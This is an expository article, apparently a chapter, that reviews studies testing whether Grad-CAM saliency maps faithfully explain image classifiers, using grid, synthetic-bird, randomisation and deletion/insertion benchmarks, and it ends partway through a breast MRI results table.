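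A network with pooling can produce the same error if it pools only part of the image. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used partial pooling to test Grad-CAM on VGG-11 and ResNet-18 in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 0.99 confidence. In the main test, DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three.

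The top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, for example two dogs of one breed. A faithful map for the top-left score would not highlight the bottom-right photograph, but Grad-CAM's maps from the last layer highlighted both.

For example, suppose a network has one channel with a weight of 1, and both cells of its feature map contain 4. An ordinary head averages the cells, so the score is 4 and each cell contributes 2, which is what Grad-CAM assigns. Now suppose the head uses only the first cell. The score is still 4, but all of it comes from that cell. The gradients are 1 and 0, which Grad-CAM averages to 0.5, so it wrongly assigns 2 to each cell again.

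So this result isn't evidence against Grad-CAM on an unmodified ResNet-18, where the second dog would contribute to the score. Rao and colleagues concede that DiFull is an artificial setup that typical networks don't have. They also tested DiPart, a less artificial version in which the convolutional layers process the whole grid and only the pooling is separate. Grad-CAM's results were very similar.

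Rao and colleagues compared these tests with an older one, the grid pointing game, in which an ordinary network is given a grid of four photographs, each of a different class. The score is the share of a map's positive total that falls on the photograph of the chosen class, so a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map 0.25. Grad-CAM does well when it uses the last layer, but a low score is hard to interpret. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, features of one may raise the network's score for the other, and a map that highlights both is then correct. Rao and colleagues found that many apparent failures were of this kind, with highlights on features that the network might have used.

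Rao and colleagues also compared explanation methods at the same layer. Grad-CAM normally explains only the head, starting from feature maps that already separate objects fairly well. Methods that trace gradients back to the pixels have to explain the whole network, which is much harder. Two of these methods, integrated gradients and input times gradient, did about as well as Grad-CAM in the grid pointing game when applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. In DiFull, they also left the disconnected photographs dark, but Grad-CAM did not. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over pixel-level methods therefore comes from its easier task.

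At the pixel level, Grad-CAM loses this advantage. Rao and colleagues report that on VGG-11 its median score in the grid pointing game fell below that of a uniform map. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), which extends the study, tested seven networks, including VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. In all seven, Grad-CAM located the right photograph poorly except near the final layer.

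One of their results does support Grad-CAM. They computed integrated gradients at the pixel level, which gives a noisy map based on the whole network, and then blurred the map. On VGG-11, a suitable amount of blur raised the rank correlation between this method's scores and Grad-CAM's in the grid pointing game from 0.34 to 0.80. On ResNet-18, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.63. So after blurring, a method that starts from the pixels tends to succeed and fail on the same grids as Grad-CAM. However, the correlations compare only scores, and two maps can have the same score while highlighting different parts of a photograph.

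None of the grid tests checks which part of the correct photograph the map highlights. A map for the top-left dog would still get a perfect score if it highlighted the grass beside the dog in the same photograph.

### Synthetic birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests smaller details with 50,500 rendered images of artificial birds. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers could remove one part, such as the beak, and leave everything else in the image unchanged, which let them measure how much the class score depended on each part. They also included birds with missing parts in the training images, so a drop in the score is unlikely to occur just because the altered image is unfamiliar to the network.

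They scored each explanation method on three properties, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is high if the highlighted parts are enough for the network to recognise the species, removing them changes its answer, and the map leaves unimportant parts dark.
- Correctness compares the ranking of the parts in the map with the ranking of the drops in the score when each part is missing. A value of 0.5 means no correlation.
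- Contrastivity tests whether maps for two different classes highlight the parts that belong to each. Guessing would give about 0.5.

These are the results for Grad-CAM:

| Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had the highest mean score of the six methods that Hesse and colleagues tested, just ahead of integrated gradients at 0.85. That lead is too small to matter, because retraining the network could change a method's mean score by up to 0.039. When they kept only the parts that Grad-CAM highlighted, VGG-16 gave the same answer for 97% of the images, and when they removed those parts, the answer changed for 93%. On ResNet-50, the figures were 74% and 69%. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes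 the image as a sequence of patches, Grad-CAM's maps for different classes were no better than chance at highlighting the right parts.

The correctness scores are rescaled rank correlations, and the rescaling makes them look better than they are. Without it, Grad-CAM's average rank correlation is 0.5 on VGG-16 and only 0.1 on ResNet-50, so its maps for ResNet-50 carried almost no information about which parts of the bird mattered more than others. Other methods also scored low on ResNet-50, where the best rescaled score was 0.59, for integrated gradients.

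This result is consistent with the mathematics, even though ResNet-50 has the CAM head, for which Grad-CAM divides the score exactly, and VGG-16 does not. The proof concerns cells in the last feature maps, while this test concerns parts of the image. A cell over the bird's wing has a large receptive field and may contain information about the beak, so removing the beak can change the values in many cells, including cells far from it. The map correctly reports how much each cell added to the score but still poorly identifies which part of the bird was responsible.

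Other causes probably contribute. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse maps do badly because the bird parts are fairly small. All six methods also had lower means on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, so the difference isn't due to Grad-CAM alone, although its drop of 0.17 was the largest. The correctness test removes one part at a time, so, like other erasure tests, it assumes that the parts contribute independently. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true of a real network.

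### Planting a feature that the network must use

Making a network depend on a planted feature is harder than it seems. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2020) used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on them could classify images from the background alone, and the paper concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate with the animals alone, so a map that highlighted the dog could have been right.

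They avoided this problem by taking photographs of two bird species, replacing each label with the result of a coin toss, and adding an artefact to every image with a positive label. The artefact was a watermark, a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of altered colour or a stripe of noise. Because the birds carry no information about the random labels, a network with an accuracy near 100% must be using the artefact. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks trained this way, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%.

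For these networks, nearly all of the map's total should fall in the region where the artefact can appear. None of the five methods tested, including Grad-CAM, achieved this consistently. The best method, SHAP, which is derived from Shapley values, placed 69% of its total in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Grad-CAM did worse, although ResNet-34 has the CAM head. As with the artificial birds, an exact division of the score among cells didn't reliably identify the right pixels.

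One difficulty is that the absence of a feature can also be evidence. A network that has learned to detect a watermark may output "negative" whenever there is none. Zhou, Booth and colleagues therefore counted the whole region where a watermark could have been as correct, even in images without one. The methods still often did better when the watermark was present. A doctor reading the map for a healthy patient faces the same problem, because the evidence may be the absence of a tumour anywhere in the image.

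They also varied how visible the artefacts were. No method could reliably reveal the faint ones, which users most need help finding because they are easy to overlook. During training, the network's growing accuracy showed that it was using the artefact more, but Grad-CAM's maps did not clearly shift towards the artefact.

Two other benchmarks give results more favourable to Grad-CAM. In one of them, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) found that Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps were the least likely of the methods they tested to highlight unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues object that the networks in this benchmark could have ignored some of the features that were supposed to be important. That objection probably matters less here, because the result is about unimportant features.

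In *AttributionLab* (2023), which tested explanation methods in controlled environments, Grad-CAM passed a faithfulness test for features that raise the output. The test excluded features that lower the output, because Grad-CAM cannot show them, and smoothed the right answer to allow for coarse maps. Grad-CAM can therefore roughly locate positive evidence in some controlled settings. The tests with planted artefacts are stricter, because they include cases where the absence of a feature is evidence and require nearly all of the map to fall in the right region.

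### From built networks to ordinary ones

In all of these experiments, the right answer is known because the networks or images are unusual. An ordinary classifier has no dead zone and isn't trained on labels chosen by coin toss. The experiments show that Grad-CAM can make certain errors, but they don't measure how often it makes them on ordinary tasks such as reading chest X-rays. Hesse and colleagues say that their bird images are not fully representative of natural images and recommend combining their tests with others on real photographs.

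To narrow this gap, Zhou, Booth and colleagues suggest that developers first train other networks that are guaranteed to use a known feature, and check that the explanation method finds it, before explaining the network they care about. A hospital could add a faint mark to its own X-rays, randomise the labels as in the bird experiment, and see whether Grad-CAM highlights the mark. The trial network should have the same architecture and target layer as the real one, because Grad-CAM's accuracy differed greatly between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on the same birds.

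## Tests that scramble the weights or the labels

Testing Grad-CAM against a known correct heatmap requires a specially trained network. An easier test works on any trained network and needs no correct heatmap for comparison. Researchers scramble what the network has learned, compute the heatmap again and check whether it has changed.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They were concerned that people accept heatmaps because they look right. An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network, yet its output looks strikingly like the heatmaps of some explanation methods. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a picture may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

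### How the tests work

The weight test replaces learned weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, the researchers randomise the output layer, compute a new map, then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as trained, which shows which layers the map depends on.

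When the cascade has randomised only the head, Grad-CAM's gradients change but its feature maps do not, so the new heatmap is a different weighted sum of the same maps. The feature maps change only once the cascade reaches the target layer.

For the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a second network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network could do this only by memorising the training images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

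The tests used several statistics to measure how similar two maps are. Spearman rank correlation compares how the maps rank the pixels, using either the signed values or their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The result can depend on the measure used to compare the maps. When the researchers scrambled the weights of Inception v3, the maps from integrated gradients still showed the shape of the bird, and their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high if signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

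### Grad-CAM passed and Guided Grad-CAM failed

Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps passed their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Grad-CAM's maps changed when the researchers randomised the weights, and became more disconnected in the label test. The maps from the two guided methods did not change in the weight test, however much of the network the researchers scrambled.

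This result is easy to misreport because Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM have similar names. The failure comes from guided backpropagation, whose output Guided Grad-CAM multiplies with the Grad-CAM map. Earlier theoretical work that Adebayo and colleagues cite found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, so the edges in its maps can survive when the learned weights are randomized.

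However, one measurement in the same paper is less favourable to Grad-CAM. On Inception v3, the SSIM between the original and new maps was high for Grad-CAM too. The graph's caption describes Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation as "clustered together at the top". By this measure alone, Grad-CAM looks as insensitive as the methods that failed.

The formula for SSIM suggests a reason. For a patch of map $A$ and the same patch of map $B$, it is

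$$\text{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{c_1+2\,m_A m_B}{c_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{c_2+2\,v_{AB}}{c_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the patch means, $v_A$ and $v_B$ the variances, $v_{AB}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants. The researchers used patches 5 pixels wide. Inception v3's last feature maps have 8 by 8 cells, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide when the map is enlarged to 299 pixels, and most 5-pixel patches are nearly flat. If both patches are completely flat, the second fraction is $c_2/c_2 = 1$. If both are also dark, the first fraction is 1 as well. Two Grad-CAM maps with bright spots in different places can therefore have a high SSIM because they share large dark areas.

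The paper doesn't show whether this is what happened. To calibrate SSIM, its appendix compares random noise with maps from three other methods, including plain gradients, and reports values below 0.001. It gives no such value for Grad-CAM, and noise would be the wrong comparison for a smooth map.

Another possibility is that Grad-CAM's maps stayed bright over the bird. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, so its maps should have gone dark over the bird if Grad-CAM's had, but they showed no change. Grad-CAM's published pass is therefore evidence that it responds to the weights, but not that scrambling them changes the map completely.

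### Grad-CAM on medical images

A fairer baseline for a smooth map is another smooth map from the same method. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) used this baseline to test eight explanation methods on Inception v3 networks that detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each method, the researchers computed the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. A method passed if, after complete randomisation, the SSIM between the old and new maps fell below this average, meaning that scrambling the network changed the map more than switching to a different X-ray does on average.

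Arun and colleagues conclude that all eight methods failed at least one of their four criteria, but Grad-CAM passed the weight test on both datasets. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that had failed in 2018 on the same architecture, also passed it. Whether a method passes evidently depends on the images and the threshold as well as on the method.

Grad-CAM did worse on the other criteria. For pneumothorax, its maps did not match the annotated regions significantly better than a single fixed map made by averaging all the annotations in the training and validation sets. For pneumonia, the fixed map did better than Grad-CAM. The fixed map is a weak baseline because it ignores the patient's image, but this comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

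Arun and colleagues also trained the same architecture twice from different random starting weights and compared the maps. The average SSIM between the Grad-CAM maps was below 0.5, the study's minimum standard, for pneumothorax and above it for pneumonia. They acknowledge that two networks need not have the same explanation. Networks that learned to use different evidence should get different maps, so a low SSIM doesn't necessarily mean that Grad-CAM is unfaithful.

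They also compared how well maps from trained and random networks located the disease. Grad-CAM's maps from the trained networks did better on both datasets. This is more informative than a drop in similarity because it shows that training moved the maps towards the abnormality, not just that it changed them. Guided backpropagation showed no such difference for pneumonia, even though it had passed the weight test.

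Grad-CAM doesn't always pass these tests. On networks that classified X-rays of the arm and hand, it failed a weight-scrambling test that plain gradient maps and integrated gradients passed.

### When a map should stay the same

A map that changes little after scrambling isn't always wrong. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and a trained network should use it too. The two maps will then look alike even if the explanation method is perfectly sensitive to the weights.

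To avoid this, they designed tasks for which the trained and random networks should have different maps. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They trained a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 test, passed this one because it highlighted both photographs with an untrained network but only the espresso with the trained network.

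Yona and Greenfeld showed example maps and did not test Grad-CAM. The problem they identified can make a sensitive method appear to fail but can't make an insensitive one appear to pass, so it gives no reason to doubt Grad-CAM's passing result. It does weaken the evidence against Guided Grad-CAM. They agree that an explanation must depend on the network, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to distinguish between most existing methods.

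*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason for maps to stay similar, which is that randomising a layer may barely change what the network computes. In a ResNet, skip connections carry values around a group of layers and add them back in afterwards. When the researchers randomised one convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34, its class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should also stay largely the same in that case.

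Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to dominate after the layers above them become random. Binder and colleagues didn't include Grad-CAM in their comparison, but this argument applies to it directly. Suppose we replace the weights of a CAM head with random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. Before the final ReLU and rescaling, the CAM value in cell $(i,j)$ is then also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation

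$$\tau\sqrt{\sum_k \big(A_{ij}^k\big)^2}.$$

A cell where every channel is zero stays at zero whatever the weights are. A cell whose activations are all ten times as large as another's typically gets a value ten times as large, although the ReLU sets it to zero if it is negative. So if a dog activates many channels and the sky activates almost none, a random head may still produce a map that is brightest on the dog. That brightness would reflect what the convolutional layers respond to and contain no information about the class.

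Binder and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures. They prove that unrelated noise gives close to the lowest possible SSIM, because the covariance in the formula is then zero. A method can therefore improve its score by producing noisier maps. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which helps explain why they do so well in these tests. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, which puts them at a disadvantage. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to randomisation, not to rank the methods that pass.

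### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two modifications in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One, the smooth version, adds slight random noise to 50 copies of the image and averages their maps before measuring similarity. This removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomises the network from the input upwards, which disrupts the strong activations that would otherwise persist. Smoothing left most of the difference between methods in place, reducing the largest difference in SSIM from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

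The efficient version avoids similarity measures. It sorts the values of a map into bins and computes their entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. If $H(e)$ is the entropy of the original map and $H(\hat e)$ the entropy after complete randomisation, the score is

$$q=\frac{H(\hat e)-H(e)}{H(e)}.$$

The idea is that a random network's map should be less orderly, so a faithful method should get a positive score. The score suits Grad-CAM poorly because the bins record how often each value occurs but not where. If randomisation moves the bright spot from the dog to the grass without changing its shape, the score is 0. If the map goes completely flat, its entropy is 0 and the score is −1, the lowest possible, even though a blank map is a sensible explanation of a network that has learned nothing.

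Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a small network called LeNet. In some settings, Grad-CAM ranked below a map of random values by a small margin. This ranking is weak evidence against Grad-CAM because the original test rewards noise and because of how the efficient test scores flat maps. The maps from all ten methods, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree when the researchers randomised the network, so all ten methods passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

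The researchers also rated how reliable the tests are by checking whether the results withstood small disturbances and reacted to large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test and its two repaired versions all scored between 0.52 and 0.74. On VGG-16, with a set of methods that included Grad-CAM, the efficient version scored 0.630 and the original 0.637. The repairs address real faults, but they don't make the test precise enough to measure how faithful Grad-CAM is.

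### The check in current practice

Recent papers often include a weight test as a quick check before interpreting their heatmaps. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) did so in *AgroVisNet*, which presents a small network for recognising diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. Their photographs show leaves and roots against a uniform background, so they wanted to make sure the network had not learned to use the background. When they randomised the weights in the network's head and final stage, the Grad-CAM maps, which had highlighted the leaf, became nearly uniform. They concluded that the highlighting came from the learned weights and not from edges in the photograph.

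That conclusion is reasonable, but the test was limited. Mandal and colleagues stopped the cascade after the final stage and presented example maps without a similarity score. They didn't treat the test as sufficient, and added deletion and insertion tests. The same maps that passed the weight test did no better than chance in the deletion test, which measures whether the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction. Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the predicted probability no faster than removing pixels in random order.

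A similarity score is easier to interpret with upper and lower reference points. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* compares each randomised map's correlation with the original against a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 trained heads, and the floor is the agreement with the map of a different image of the same class. If the correlation stays near the ceiling, the map isn't responding to changes in the network. If it falls to the floor, the randomised map is no more similar to the original than the different image's map is.

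Other papers conclude too much when Grad-CAM passes these tests. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* randomised the weights of three networks from the top layer down, found that the SSIM of the Grad-CAM maps fell, and took this as confirmation that the maps were reliable. *Exploring interpretability in deep learning prediction of successful ablation therapy*, a paper on treating an irregular heartbeat, cites the 2018 tests as showing that Grad-CAM can support tasks that require faithful explanations. But Adebayo and colleagues argued only that methods which fail the tests are unsuitable for such tasks, which doesn't imply that methods which pass are suitable.

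### Why a pass is not enough

A useless method that doesn't use the image at all can easily pass both tests. A program could add up the network's weights, use the total to seed a random number generator and fill the heatmap with the resulting noise. Any change to the weights, including from training on shuffled labels, would produce a completely different map, so the program would get nearly the best possible SSIM score in both tests.

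Real methods can pass for similarly poor reasons. EigenCAM ignores the class score, so randomising the head alone would leave its map unchanged and reveal the problem. But once the cascade reaches the convolutional layers, the feature maps change and EigenCAM's map changes with them, so anyone who looks only at the completely randomised network would miss the problem.

Grad-CAM uses the class score, but it can still highlight the wrong cells. In the masked VGG-16, its averaged gradients made it highlight animals in the dead zone. Those averages depend on the learned weights, so scrambling the weights would change the map. Grad-CAM could therefore pass the weight test on a network where its highlighting is known to be wrong.

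## Tests that remove or restore parts of the image

Perturbation tests directly examine whether the pixels Grad-CAM highlights matter to the prediction. Researchers alter part of the image, run the network again and compare the change in its output with the heatmap. Scrambling the weights shows only whether the heatmap depends on what the network learned.

### The original evidence for faithfulness

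Selvaraju and colleagues supported their claim that Grad-CAM is faithful by comparing heatmaps from five methods with occlusion maps, which show how much covering each patch of an image changes the class score. On 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the average rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. It was 0.220 for c-MWP (an earlier method that also works backwards from the class), 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

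A rank correlation of 0.254 means roughly that two randomly chosen locations come in the same order in both maps a little under 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion better than the other methods tested did, but not closely.

Some of the disagreement may arise because occlusion maps miss evidence that also appears elsewhere in the image. On a network with the CAM head, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map apart from the ReLU, so the gap between 0.208 and 0.254 probably comes from the changes that CAM requires to the network.

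### Deletion, insertion and average drop

Most later studies use a few standard metrics. Deletion removes pixels, starting with those that are brightest in the heatmap, usually by replacing them with a fixed colour, and tracks the probability of the class. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

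For example, suppose an image has four patches, a heatmap ranks them A, B, C, D, and the network gives "tiger cat" a probability of 0.9. Removing the patches in that order lowers the probability to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area under the curve is

$$\tfrac14\,(0.70+0.35+0.15+0.10)=0.325,$$

where each number in the brackets is the average of the probabilities before and after a step. Now suppose another map ranks the patches in the opposite order, and the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Its area is 0.675, so the first map is better by this metric.

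Average drop keeps each pixel in proportion to its brightness in the map. The researcher multiplies the image by the heatmap and runs the network on the result. If the probability was $p$ and is now $p'$, the drop is

$$\frac{\max(0,\,p-p')}{p}.$$

In average drop, a fall in probability from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as a drop of 25%, and a rise counts as zero. Increase in confidence is the share of images for which the probability rises. Average drop has a weakness, because a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score of 0%. The metric is therefore biased towards maps with large bright areas, which Grad-CAM tends to produce.

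### When the damage itself lowers the score

The main objection to all these metrics is that erasing parts of an image damages it, and the network was not trained on photographs with missing patches.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

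Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore adds a training step. In every training and test image, it removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The new network can learn to ignore the fill colour, so if accuracy still falls sharply, the missing pixels probably held useful information.

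Hooker and colleagues compared feature removal with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the 12 useless features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features (75% of the total) were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

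On ImageNet and two other sets of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. They trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in total.

A more basic difficulty is that the retrained network isn't the one the heatmap explains. Suppose each image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. If a map always marks the first pixel, deleting the marked pixel removes all the information about the label, so the map gets the best possible ROAR score. It would do so even if the original network used only the second pixel, in which case a faithful map would score badly. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) uses two-pixel images like these to prove that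 a map's ROAR score can improve while the map loses all information about the network.

Redundant evidence is a problem here too, because accuracy may not fall until all of it is removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove increasing fractions of the image and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

### Less revealing masks

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed region. If a map traces the outline of a bird, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped patch of flat colour, and the network can learn to recognise the silhouette. Accuracy then stays high even though the map highlighted the right pixels.

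*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) proposed a better way to fill in removed pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the method estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed area harder to see. With this method, retraining had little effect on how explanation methods ranked. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. The resulting benchmark, ROAD (remove and debias), therefore skips retraining.

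ROAD needs much less computation than ROAR, but it is slower than ordinary deletion because it solves a large system of equations to fill the holes in each altered image. The filled area is still artificial. Grad-CAM usually highlights one or two large blobs, so most of the missing pixels are far from any original pixel, and the filling is likely to be a smooth blur that no photograph would contain.

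### Grad-CAM's results and the advantage of smooth maps

Two studies ran ROAR with Grad-CAM, both on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that Grad-CAM and the paper's own method were among the best. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation were gone. Removing the pixels chosen by Grad-CAM lowered accuracy, and Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method.

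The 2021 paper attributes this small lead to Grad-CAM's smooth maps. When its authors smoothed their own maps, the gap closed.

Song and colleagues investigated this advantage further on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers and on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. They first compared two ways of choosing which pixels to remove without using a network. On CUB-200, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained network 71% accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left a retrained network only 28% accurate. Scattered gaps leave most of a bird's features recognisable, but a large rectangle can hide its whole head.

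They then processed the heatmaps from several methods with two simple filters, one that blurs a map and one that spreads its bright spots. The filters use neither the image nor the network, so they can't add information about what the network computed. Blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Across unprocessed maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

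Blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM, which Song and colleagues attribute to its maps already being coarse. Because Grad-CAM has the advantage of coarse maps even without blurring, its good results on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence of faithfulness unless it also beats randomly placed blobs of the same size.

### Metrics that disagree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues (2019) applied standard reliability checks to metrics of this kind, including whether different metrics agree. They found the current metrics unreliable for the network they studied. They couldn't easily separate the possible causes of this unreliability, because a score depends on the network, the explanation method and the metric together. They advise using several metrics rather than trusting any single one.

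*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) compares eight explanation methods on ImageNet photographs. The table shows its results for Grad-CAM and three other methods on ResNet-50. RISE applies many random masks to the image, one at a time, and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the classifier then gives the class. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the image. For the two blurred rows, the researchers blurred the heatmaps before scoring them.

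| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Average drop (low is good) | ROAD (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 15.0% | 0.201 |
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 14.0% | 0.170 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 96.9% | 0.292 |
| Integrated gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 45.0% | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 97.0% | 0.447 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 49.1% | 0.185 |

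Grad-CAM ranked second of the eight methods on average drop, third on insertion, fourth on ROAD and seventh on deletion. Integrated gradients had the best deletion score and one of the worst insertion scores. Reporting only one metric could therefore make either method look better than the other, depending on the metric chosen.

Methods with coarse maps tend to do well on insertion and average drop, while methods that highlight scattered pixels tend to do well on deletion. Removing the pixels with the largest gradients can change the output greatly, and Vandersmissen and Oramas compare this to adversarial attacks, which use gradients to fool a network with tiny changes. A good deletion score may therefore show that a method has found where the network is easiest to disrupt. Blurring also moved SmoothGrad from the worst ROAD score of the eight methods to a better score than Grad-CAM's.

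Vandersmissen and Oramas also compared the metrics image by image. They reversed one scale so that a high score was good on both, and found a correlation of −0.695 between insertion and deletion for Grad-CAM. Maps that did well on insertion tended to do badly on deletion, and the researchers conclude that the two metrics reflect opposing ideas of a good explanation.

That conclusion may be too strong, because part of the negative correlation may reflect differences in the network's confidence from image to image. If the network is very confident about an image, the probability tends to stay higher throughout both tests, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score whatever the map looks like. The effect is the opposite for misclassified images, because the researchers still used the true label, whose probability starts low. The conflicting rankings of the methods don't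 have this problem, because every method explained the same images.

Within a metric, Vandersmissen and Oramas varied the replacement value and whether they altered single pixels or small squares. The resulting scores had correlations of about 0.78 to 0.97, so on ImageNet, the choice between insertion and deletion seems to affect the result much more than the choice of replacement value.

### A breast MRI study in which the mask decided the result

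In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found a case where the replacement value changed the conclusion. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They computed maps for 116 test scans with each of seven methods, and measured deletion using four ways of removing a patch.

Two of the four ways of removing a patch replaced it with uniform black or white, set ten standard deviations below or above the average brightness and outside the range of any test scan. A third used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, keeps the transformer from using the patch at all, so it needs no replacement value. The table shows deletion scores for three methods and for a random order, where lower scores are better. Gradient Attention Rollout was designed for transformers.

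| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

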